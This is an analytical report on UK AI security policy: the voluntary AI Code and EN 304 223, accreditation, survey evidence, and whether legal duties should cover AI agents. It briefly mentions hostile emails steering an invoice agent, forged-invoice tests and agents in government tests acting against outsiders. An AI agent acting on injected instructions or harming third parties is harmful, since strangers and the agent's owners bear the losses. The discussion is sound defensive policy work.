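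Professional Security reports that, according to CREST, its members asked for the accreditation because clients wanted to know about their AI testing credentials. The government would like the market to work this way, with customers' questions creating demand for proof. But the evidence of demand comes from the sellers. In a post for CREST, Simpson (2026) cites research in which 85% of penetration testing providers expected clients to want more transparency about the providers' own use of AI. That finding concerns how testers work and is little evidence of whether buyers ask for secure agents.

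CREST's experience also suggests that firms sign pledges more readily than they submit to checks. More than 100 organisations signed its AI charter when it began in June, according to Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers*. Simpson reported that over 50 members had started the process for CREST's first AI accreditation, which covers testers' own use of AI, by the time it opened on 28 July. That is quite good early take-up, but starting an application is easier than passing the assessment.

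Certification of whole organisations is further along. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for companies that certify others to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS says this supports the government's aim of a trusted market in third-party AI assurance. A certificate shows that a company has a process for governing its AI, but not that a particular agent has narrow permissions.

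Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic security certificate, covers firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and protection against malware. It has no separate control for AI, but an agent's accounts and the computers it runs on are ordinary IT, so they can fall within a firm's assessment. An assessor could confirm that an administrator's login has strong protection without asking whether the agent needed it.

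### Buying power

As a large customer, the government could require its suppliers to follow the Code. It already requires Cyber Essentials for some central government contracts. Some respondents, fewer than 15% of those answering, suggested using procurement to promote the Code. DSIT replied that it was working with colleagues on procurement and other areas to keep the work aligned, but it did not commit to requiring suppliers or departments to follow the Code. No general requirement seems to have followed.

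Departments can set rules for their own staff without legislation. Defra's restrictions on MCP servers bind its project teams, but they cover connectors, not the whole Code. Requiring every department to meet the Code before deploying an agent would create informed buyers and examples for others to copy. It would also need people to check compliance, which may explain some of the caution.

The Code itself encourages adoption through purchasing. Under provision 2.7, a firm should make sure that its external providers follow the Code. If every firm did so, the Code would spread from customers to suppliers. Provision 6.6 similarly recommends that contracts with cloud operators support some of its requirements. Both provisions are only recommendations, however, so a firm can still choose a cheap provider that does not follow the Code.

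### A supplier asked for proof

Suppose a software company sells an invoice agent as an online service, and a housing association asks it to show that the agent meets EN 304 223. The company built the agent and runs it, so it is both Developer and System Operator. It could start by listing the 49 requirements, marking those that fall on it and attaching evidence to each. The most useful evidence for an agent might look like this:

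| Provision | Evidence the supplier could produce | What the customer should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6, permissions | A reason for every permission, and a dated export of the actual settings from the mail and payment services | Have the settings changed since? |
| 5.1.2-4, outside components | Risk assessments of the model and each connector | What happens when a connector's maker updates it? |
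| 5.1.3-2, unresolved threats | A written warning that a hostile email may steer the agent | What limits the damage? |
| 5.1.4-3, human oversight | Results from forged invoices placed in the approval queue | Would our own staff do as well? |
| 5.2.2-5, incident plan | A record of a drill, with the time taken to stop every copy of the agent | Who is on duty on a Sunday? |
| 5.2.5-1, security testing | A report from an outside tester | Which attacks did the tester try? |
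| 5.4.2-1, logging | The log of one payment, from email to bank | Can the agent alter the log? |

The export of settings and the record of the drill are better evidence than a policy document, which shows only what the supplier intends. The customer can check requirement 5.2.2-4 without help, because it obliges the supplier to publish its policy on reporting vulnerabilities. A supplier that claims to meet the standard but has no such policy on its website has probably not worked through the list of requirements.

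If a tester sends 200 forged invoices and none produces a wrong payment, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1.5%, or three wrong payments in every 200 attempts. An attacker who studies the agent may also find a method that the tester didn't try. The housing association should therefore give more weight to a rule in the payment software that limits payments to accounts in the ledger than to the test results, and ask to see the software refuse a payment to an account outside it.

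The supplier might also offer certificates. Accelleo, a company that works in defence, uses its certification to ISO 42001 and to ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, to help persuade customers. Its security chief says in a release from its certifier, BSI, that assurance in defence "cannot rely on a single standard", so the company has also mapped its work to other frameworks. The release is publicity, but the approach is sensible. For the housing association, the certificates would answer questions about the supplier's organisation but would not settle most of the points in the table above.

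All of this evidence can go out of date within days, because the supplier may change the model, the prompt or a connector. When ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuing assessment, it said that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems in general. A small supplier could do a simpler form of continuing assessment by rerunning its forged-invoice tests after every change and sending the customer the results.

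The housing association can then put the main points into the contract. It could name the exact version of the standard, attach the list of permissions and require the supplier to ask before adding to it. The supplier would then break the contract if it gave the agent access to a second bank account without asking, even though the standard is voluntary.

This works because the supplier wants the sale. The bookkeeper's firm could send the same questions to the vendor of the model inside its own agent, but as one small customer among many, it would probably get the vendor's standard security documents and have to decide whether they were good enough.

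## Whether voluntary guidance is enough

The housing association can write security into its contract because the supplier wants its business. The stranger who receives a false demand for payment from a badly run agent has no contract with anyone. The case for a legal duty starts from people like him, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An insecure agent harms people other than its owner, so the owner has too little reason to secure it.
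2. Buyers cannot see how secure an agent is, so they do not reward vendors who take more care.
3. The organisations that follow voluntary codes are mostly those that were careful already.
4. The law should therefore require a minimum from everyone.

Few respondents to the 2024 call for views wanted compulsory requirements, whether immediately or later, and DSIT does not name them. Calls for a mandate were a frequent theme among the 28 people who explained why they disagreed with DSIT's analysis of the alternatives. DSIT called a theme frequent if at least 15% raised it, so as few as five people could have asked for a mandate. A few other respondents agreed with DSIT that regulation would be a burden, particularly for smaller companies. DSIT did not rule out a mandate, and described promoting the Code and developing the standard as its priority "for now".

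### Harm to others, and what buyers can see

The July tests at the AI Security Institute support the premise about harm to others, since the agents acted against people with no connection to the tests. The premise that owners have a weak incentive also has some support in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the main official survey of the subject, which covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median perceived cost to the business of the most disruptive one was £0, and 5% put it at about £4,000 or more. A firm that loses nothing when a criminal uses its mailbox to defraud its customers has little financial reason to secure the mailbox.

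Most of those breaches were phishing, though, and few can have involved agents. Some agents also pose little threat to outsiders, such as one that sorts a firm's own files and has no network connection. The premise supports a duty for agents that contact strangers, move money or hold other people's data, a narrower group than the "AI systems" the Code covers.

The premise about buyers is only partly right, because many do not check their suppliers' security. In the same survey, 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and 11% required suppliers to hold any security standard or accreditation. One medium-sized company told interviewers it had bought a customer database that did not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), even though its representative had pointed this out before the purchase.

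The share of large businesses that require suppliers to have Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year, although DSIT advises caution with these figures because the sample is small. If the rise continues, it may soon be normal for a housing association to ask suppliers for proof, but the bookkeeper's firm will still have no leverage. A law that only made vendors publish more information would therefore help buyers who already ask for proof, while a minimum standard would also protect those who don't, and their customers.

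### No official figure for use of the Code

DSIT's breaches survey does not measure how many organisations know of the AI Code. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, interviewers read half of the businesses a list of government schemes and asked which they had heard of. The list includes the Cyber Governance Code and the Software Security Code but not the AI Code. DSIT published its *AI Cyber Security Survey* in April 2024, before the AI Code existed.

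The nearest evidence is on AI security in general. In the 2025/2026 survey, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process and 6% were considering it. DSIT asked this combined 31% whether they had practices or processes to manage the security risks:

| Answer | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI |
|---|---|
| Have them in place | 24% |
| Plan to have them within 12 months | 38% |
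| Have no plans | 31% |

The 24% amounts to about 7% of all businesses. It probably understates how common such practices are among firms that already use AI, because the group includes some that are only considering it and have nothing to secure yet. But it may overstate how well those firms are protected, since a one-line rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot could count as a practice. The published results do not separate agents from other AI tools.

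These figures do not show whether any of the 24% used the Code or, if they did, whether it improved their security. Nobody can compare followers with non-followers, or tell whether adoption is rising or falling, so neither supporters of a mandate nor DSIT can show whether the voluntary approach is working. Adding the AI Code to the list that interviewers already read out would be a cheap first step, though it would measure awareness rather than use.

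### What the other schemes suggest

DSIT launched two sister codes in 2025, the Cyber Governance Code in April and the Software Security Code in May. Awareness of them gives a rough idea of how well known a new government code becomes in its first months.

| Heard of it | All businesses | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Governance Code | 16% | 14% | 18% | 32% | 51% |
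| Software Security Code | 22% | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% |
| Cyber Essentials | 17% | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |

The answers seem to overstate awareness. More businesses said they had heard of a software code that was a few months old than of Cyber Essentials, which dates from 2014. Some people probably found the name familiar without knowing the document. When interviewers asked where organisations got their security advice, mostly without offering a list, 1% of businesses named the NCSC, while 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. For the bookkeeper's firm, the person who needs to know the Code is probably whoever maintains its computers.

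Businesses that know about government guidance often do not act on it. Among those that recalled at least one government scheme or piece of guidance, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing, up from 39% the year before. Smaller businesses told interviewers that they wanted simple, step-by-step guides and that existing guidance seemed to suit larger organisations.

More than a decade after Cyber Essentials launched, 5% of businesses said they held it. Among large businesses the figure was 35%, up from 21% a year earlier. This partly supports the premise that voluntary schemes reach those who were already careful, but large firms also have more staff and more customers asking for certificates. In addition, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers. Many firms evidently do what the scheme asks without joining it, so low uptake of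 the AI Code, if somebody measured it, would not prove that agents were insecure.

A second survey, DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), follows the same organisations over time. In the summer of 2025 it covered 521 businesses, nearly all medium or large, and 273 high-income charities. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to improve their basic controls afterwards, while those with minor incidents showed no clear change. This suggests that voluntary security depends a good deal on past harm, as well as on caution. That is a poor way to get agents secured, because an insecure agent may harm people outside the organisation that runs it.

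Some organisations also stop following good practice. Of those that formally assessed their suppliers' security at one interview, 37% had stopped by the next, while only 16% of the others had started. A firm that checks an agent's connectors carefully in its first year may not do so in its second, and a voluntary code would not require it to resume.

### The case against a mandate

Besides cost, there are three objections to binding rules. One is that the technology and the standards are immature. The six agencies' joint guidance acknowledges this about the standards, and DSIT met the same problem with red teaming. Until tests are defined, a regulator would struggle to fine firms for failing them.

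Another argument against binding rules is that they would fix today's controls in place. If Parliament had enacted the joint guidance's low-risk rule in May 2026, the law would have been stricter than the NCSC's own advice by August. Even with a voluntary Code, DSIT moved the content of a draft provision on staff awareness to the guide, which it can revise more easily, so that the Code would remain relevant as technology changed.

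This objection is strong against detailed rules but weaker against general ones, because a law can require "appropriate" security and leave the details to standards that change. Under such a law, though, the bookkeeper's firm would not know in advance whether a £500 approval threshold was appropriate.

The third objection is that compliance can displace security. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises it in *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025), though it otherwise welcomes the guidance as a very positive step. In the firm's experience, organisations have met a standard in full and still had poor security, and a dogmatic focus on compliance can work against security, especially when both share one budget. If the bookkeeper's firm spends its whole £2,000 budget on a consultant to document the agent, it has nothing left for a separate log server.

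Mishcon de Reya gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and others see something similar in official measures. CFOtech UK's *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (2026) reports industry critics arguing that DSIT's survey emphasises policies, training and certification, and that its stable results hide a decline in real resilience. The critics' businesses may benefit from this view, and the article provides little evidence to test it.

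The objection is a weaker argument against legislation than it seems, though, because Mishcon de Reya was criticising voluntary guidance. A large customer that demands a certificate can cause the same box-ticking as a regulator. The objection better supports choosing requirements that can be tested in practice. A rule that a person must be able to stop the agent within five minutes, for example, leaves less room for box-ticking than a rule that asks for a policy.

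Cost remains a problem for small organisations. Respondents to DSIT also doubted whether they could find people with the right skills. DSIT then commissioned a market study and reported that a significant number of UK services matched parts of the Code, but did not show that a ten-person business could afford them. Mishcon de Reya thinks the example controls may be hard for start-ups that make AI tools, which matters because many agents come from such companies.

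### Duties that already apply

Alongside the Code, two existing legal regimes could already apply to some insecure agents, and a bill would widen one of them.

| Law | Who must comply | An agent it could reach | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data | One that forwards a mailbox to a stranger | Harm that involves no personal data |
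| Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital services | One with access to a water company's systems | Nearly all small businesses |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Would add data centres, managed service providers and others | One that an IT provider runs on clients' systems | Developers and users of agents as such |

Data protection law applies most widely. Article 32 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection statute, requires organisations to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure personal data, taking account of the risk, the state of the art and the cost. The bookkeeper's mailbox holds names, addresses and the bank details of self-employed suppliers. If a hostile email makes the agent leak them, the Information Commissioner's Office can investigate, and fines for failing to keep data secure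 can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A small firm would not face a fine near that size, but it would have to justify its security choices.

Several of the harms that concern the NCSC need not involve personal data, so data protection law offers little protection against an agent that pays a limited company twice or submits malicious code to an open-source project. Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with data protection law either. DSIT consulted the regulator to keep the Code consistent with that law, but removed the provision containing data protection requirements after respondents argued that they did not belong in the principle on threats.

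The NIS Regulations require operators in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to manage the security risks to the systems their services rely on. An agent with access to a treatment plant's controls is part of those systems, so the regulations cover it without needing to mention agents. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a report of the Commons debate by Valerie Vaz MP, describes the regulations as the UK's only cross-sector cyber rules. The bookkeeper's firm is not in any of the sectors they cover.

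The Bill amends those regulations. Its long title, given on its UK Parliament page, limits it to systems used in connection with "essential activities". *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists the new categories as data centres, designated critical suppliers, managed service providers and large load controllers, which manage large electricity loads remotely. The list includes neither AI developers nor organisations that deploy agents.

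The Bill could still affect agents indirectly. Many small firms pay a managed service provider to run their IT, and a provider within the Bill's scope would have to secure any agent it used to administer clients' computers. According to Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms industry body, the Bill would also widen the definition of an incident to include events capable of affecting systems even if no data is compromised. The wider definition would suit agents, which often fail by taking a wrong action rather than by leaking data. Kennedys also expects additional contractual controls, which could pass some of the duties on to suppliers.

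The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and it was still not law in August 2026. It moved from the Commons to the Lords on 25 June, and peers were due to begin examining it in committee on 1 September, according to ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance information site. Comms Council UK had expected the Bill to become law by mid-2026. ComplianceHub later estimated late 2026, and expected little practical effect until about 2028 because ministers must first consult and make detailed regulations.

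Kowalski (2026), in *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, describes the responses of regulators and industry bodies to the Bill as largely positive. The Bill places its duties on organisations whose failure would affect many others, which is easier to accept than a rule for everyone who uses an AI agent.

### The Code as evidence of reasonable care

A voluntary code can acquire legal weight if a regulator or judge uses it to decide what a careful organisation would have done. In 2022, for example, the Information Commissioner fined the outsourcing company Interserve £4.4 million after a phishing attack exposed staff data, judging its security partly against NCSC guidance. The AI Code seems well suited to the same use. It is free, official and specific about matters such as permissions, so a firm would struggle to argue that the measures were unknown.

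DSIT's AI Code has no special legal standing. Under Article 32 of the UK GDPR, an organisation can point to a code of conduct that the regulator has approved as one sign of compliance, but DSIT's Code is not one of these. The Highway Code has a stronger status because Parliament has provided that either side in a court case may rely on a road user's breach of it to help establish or disprove liability. No statute gives the AI Code that status, so a judge could consider it as evidence but would not have to give it any particular weight.

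A claimant must also show that the firm owed him a duty of care before its standard of care matters. That can be difficult after a cyber attack. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim over stolen data, partly because data protection law already governed the matter. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, the usual result of a misdirected payment.

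Contracts offer an easier route. A business that supplies a service to another must normally use reasonable care and skill. If the bookkeeper's IT supplier set up the invoice agent with an administrator's login and never assessed the risk, Provision 2.6 would give her firm a simple way to show that the supplier fell short of ordinary good practice, even if the contract didn't mention the Code.

Breaching the Code would hurt a firm's case more than complying with it would help. A court or regulator looks at what a careful organisation would have known when the harm occurred. If a firm's agent went wrong in November 2026 and the firm had ignored the NCSC's August advice on sandboxes and stopping agents, it could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed the Code, which dates from January 2025. This gives the later advice some force without legislation, but only after someone has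 been harmed and is able to pursue a case.

### How the connected-device code became law

The government has already turned one voluntary security code, for consumer connected devices such as cameras, speakers and smart doorbells, first into a European standard and then into legal duties. The AI Code has so far followed the same path more quickly.

| Step | Connected devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
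| Voluntary UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 (TS 103 645) | April 2025 (TS 104 223) |
| European standard | June 2020 (EN 303 645) | December 2025 (EN 304 223) |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Duties in force | 29 April 2024 | None |

Ministers introduced the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 after deciding that the market was not improving quickly enough by itself. The best-known uptake figures come from the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body that checked whether device makers gave the public a way to report security flaws, one of the code's first recommendations. About 10% of makers did in 2018 and about 27% in 2022.

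Uptake had therefore nearly tripled in four years but still left out almost three-quarters of the companies. That growth may not be a fair measure of what voluntary guidance achieves. The government began consulting on legislation in May 2019, seven months after it published the code, so some makers were presumably preparing for a law. The figures also cover companies around the world, some of which may have paid little attention to Britain.

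Parliament did not enact the whole code. It had 13 guidelines, and the first legal requirements took up three matters:

- A device must not come with a universal default password.
- The maker must publish a way to report security problems.
- The maker must say for how long, at a minimum, it will provide security updates.

An inspector can check all three requirements using the device and its documents, without judging whether the design is good. The law removes a few common faults but does not make a camera secure. It also places duties on importers and distributors, while the AI Code mostly leaves out their counterparts.

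### How far the precedent fits agents

AI agents share the problems that persuaded ministers to act on connected devices. Buyers cannot inspect the software of a camera or an agent, and an insecure one can harm strangers. In 2016 attackers used the Mirai malware to take over large numbers of cameras and routers, many through default passwords. They then used the devices to attack other people's services, often without the owners noticing.

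The analogy with the device law weakens because the firm using an agent may also have built it. A camera leaves the factory with its main security features in place, but the bookkeeper's firm assembled its own agent from a model, a connector and a prompt, and the agent's safety depends on the permissions the firm chose. A duty on the model's vendor would not cover those choices, and the firm is the party least able to meet such a duty itself. The device law also protects consumers, whereas businesses use many agents internally.

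Agents also change more often than devices such as cameras, which may receive a few updates a year. Editing one sentence in a tool description can change what an agent does the same afternoon. And no single fault in agents is quite like the default password, which is common, dangerous and simple to ban. Excessive permission comes closest, but whether a permission is excessive depends on the task.

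Some of the NCSC's and DSIT's advice would still meet the test that the device law applied. An inspector could check fairly quickly whether a vendor publishes a contact for reporting faults, whether an agent has its own account, whether its outgoing messages identify who runs it, and whether somebody can stop it at any hour. These measures don't depend on a particular model or on solving prompt injection, so the immaturity of the technology is a weak objection to requiring them. They also protect outsiders, who benefit least from the voluntary approach.

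A duty limited to those points, and to agents that contact outsiders or move money, looks more defensible than making the Code compulsory. It would not have protected the bookkeeper from a forged invoice, since an agent can have its own account and a working off switch and still pay a fraudster. The evidence for it is indirect, because nobody has measured how many agents lack these features. General duties such as Article 32, or guidance, would still cover permissions, approval thresholds and the strength of a sandbox.

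Binding rules would also need a regulator to enforce them. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which polices the device rules, deals with products on sale. The NCSC is valuable to companies that report incidents partly because it is not a regulator. The Information Commissioner has the widest reach but covers only personal data.

The other difficulty is that legal duties may take years to arrive. Device makers came under them about five and a half years after the voluntary code for devices. At the same pace, duties for AI systems would begin around August 2030. Parliament could act sooner, since the European standard for AI took half as long as the one for devices. Until it does, third parties harmed by an agent will usually have to find their own way to recover their losses, unless the agent misused their personal data.
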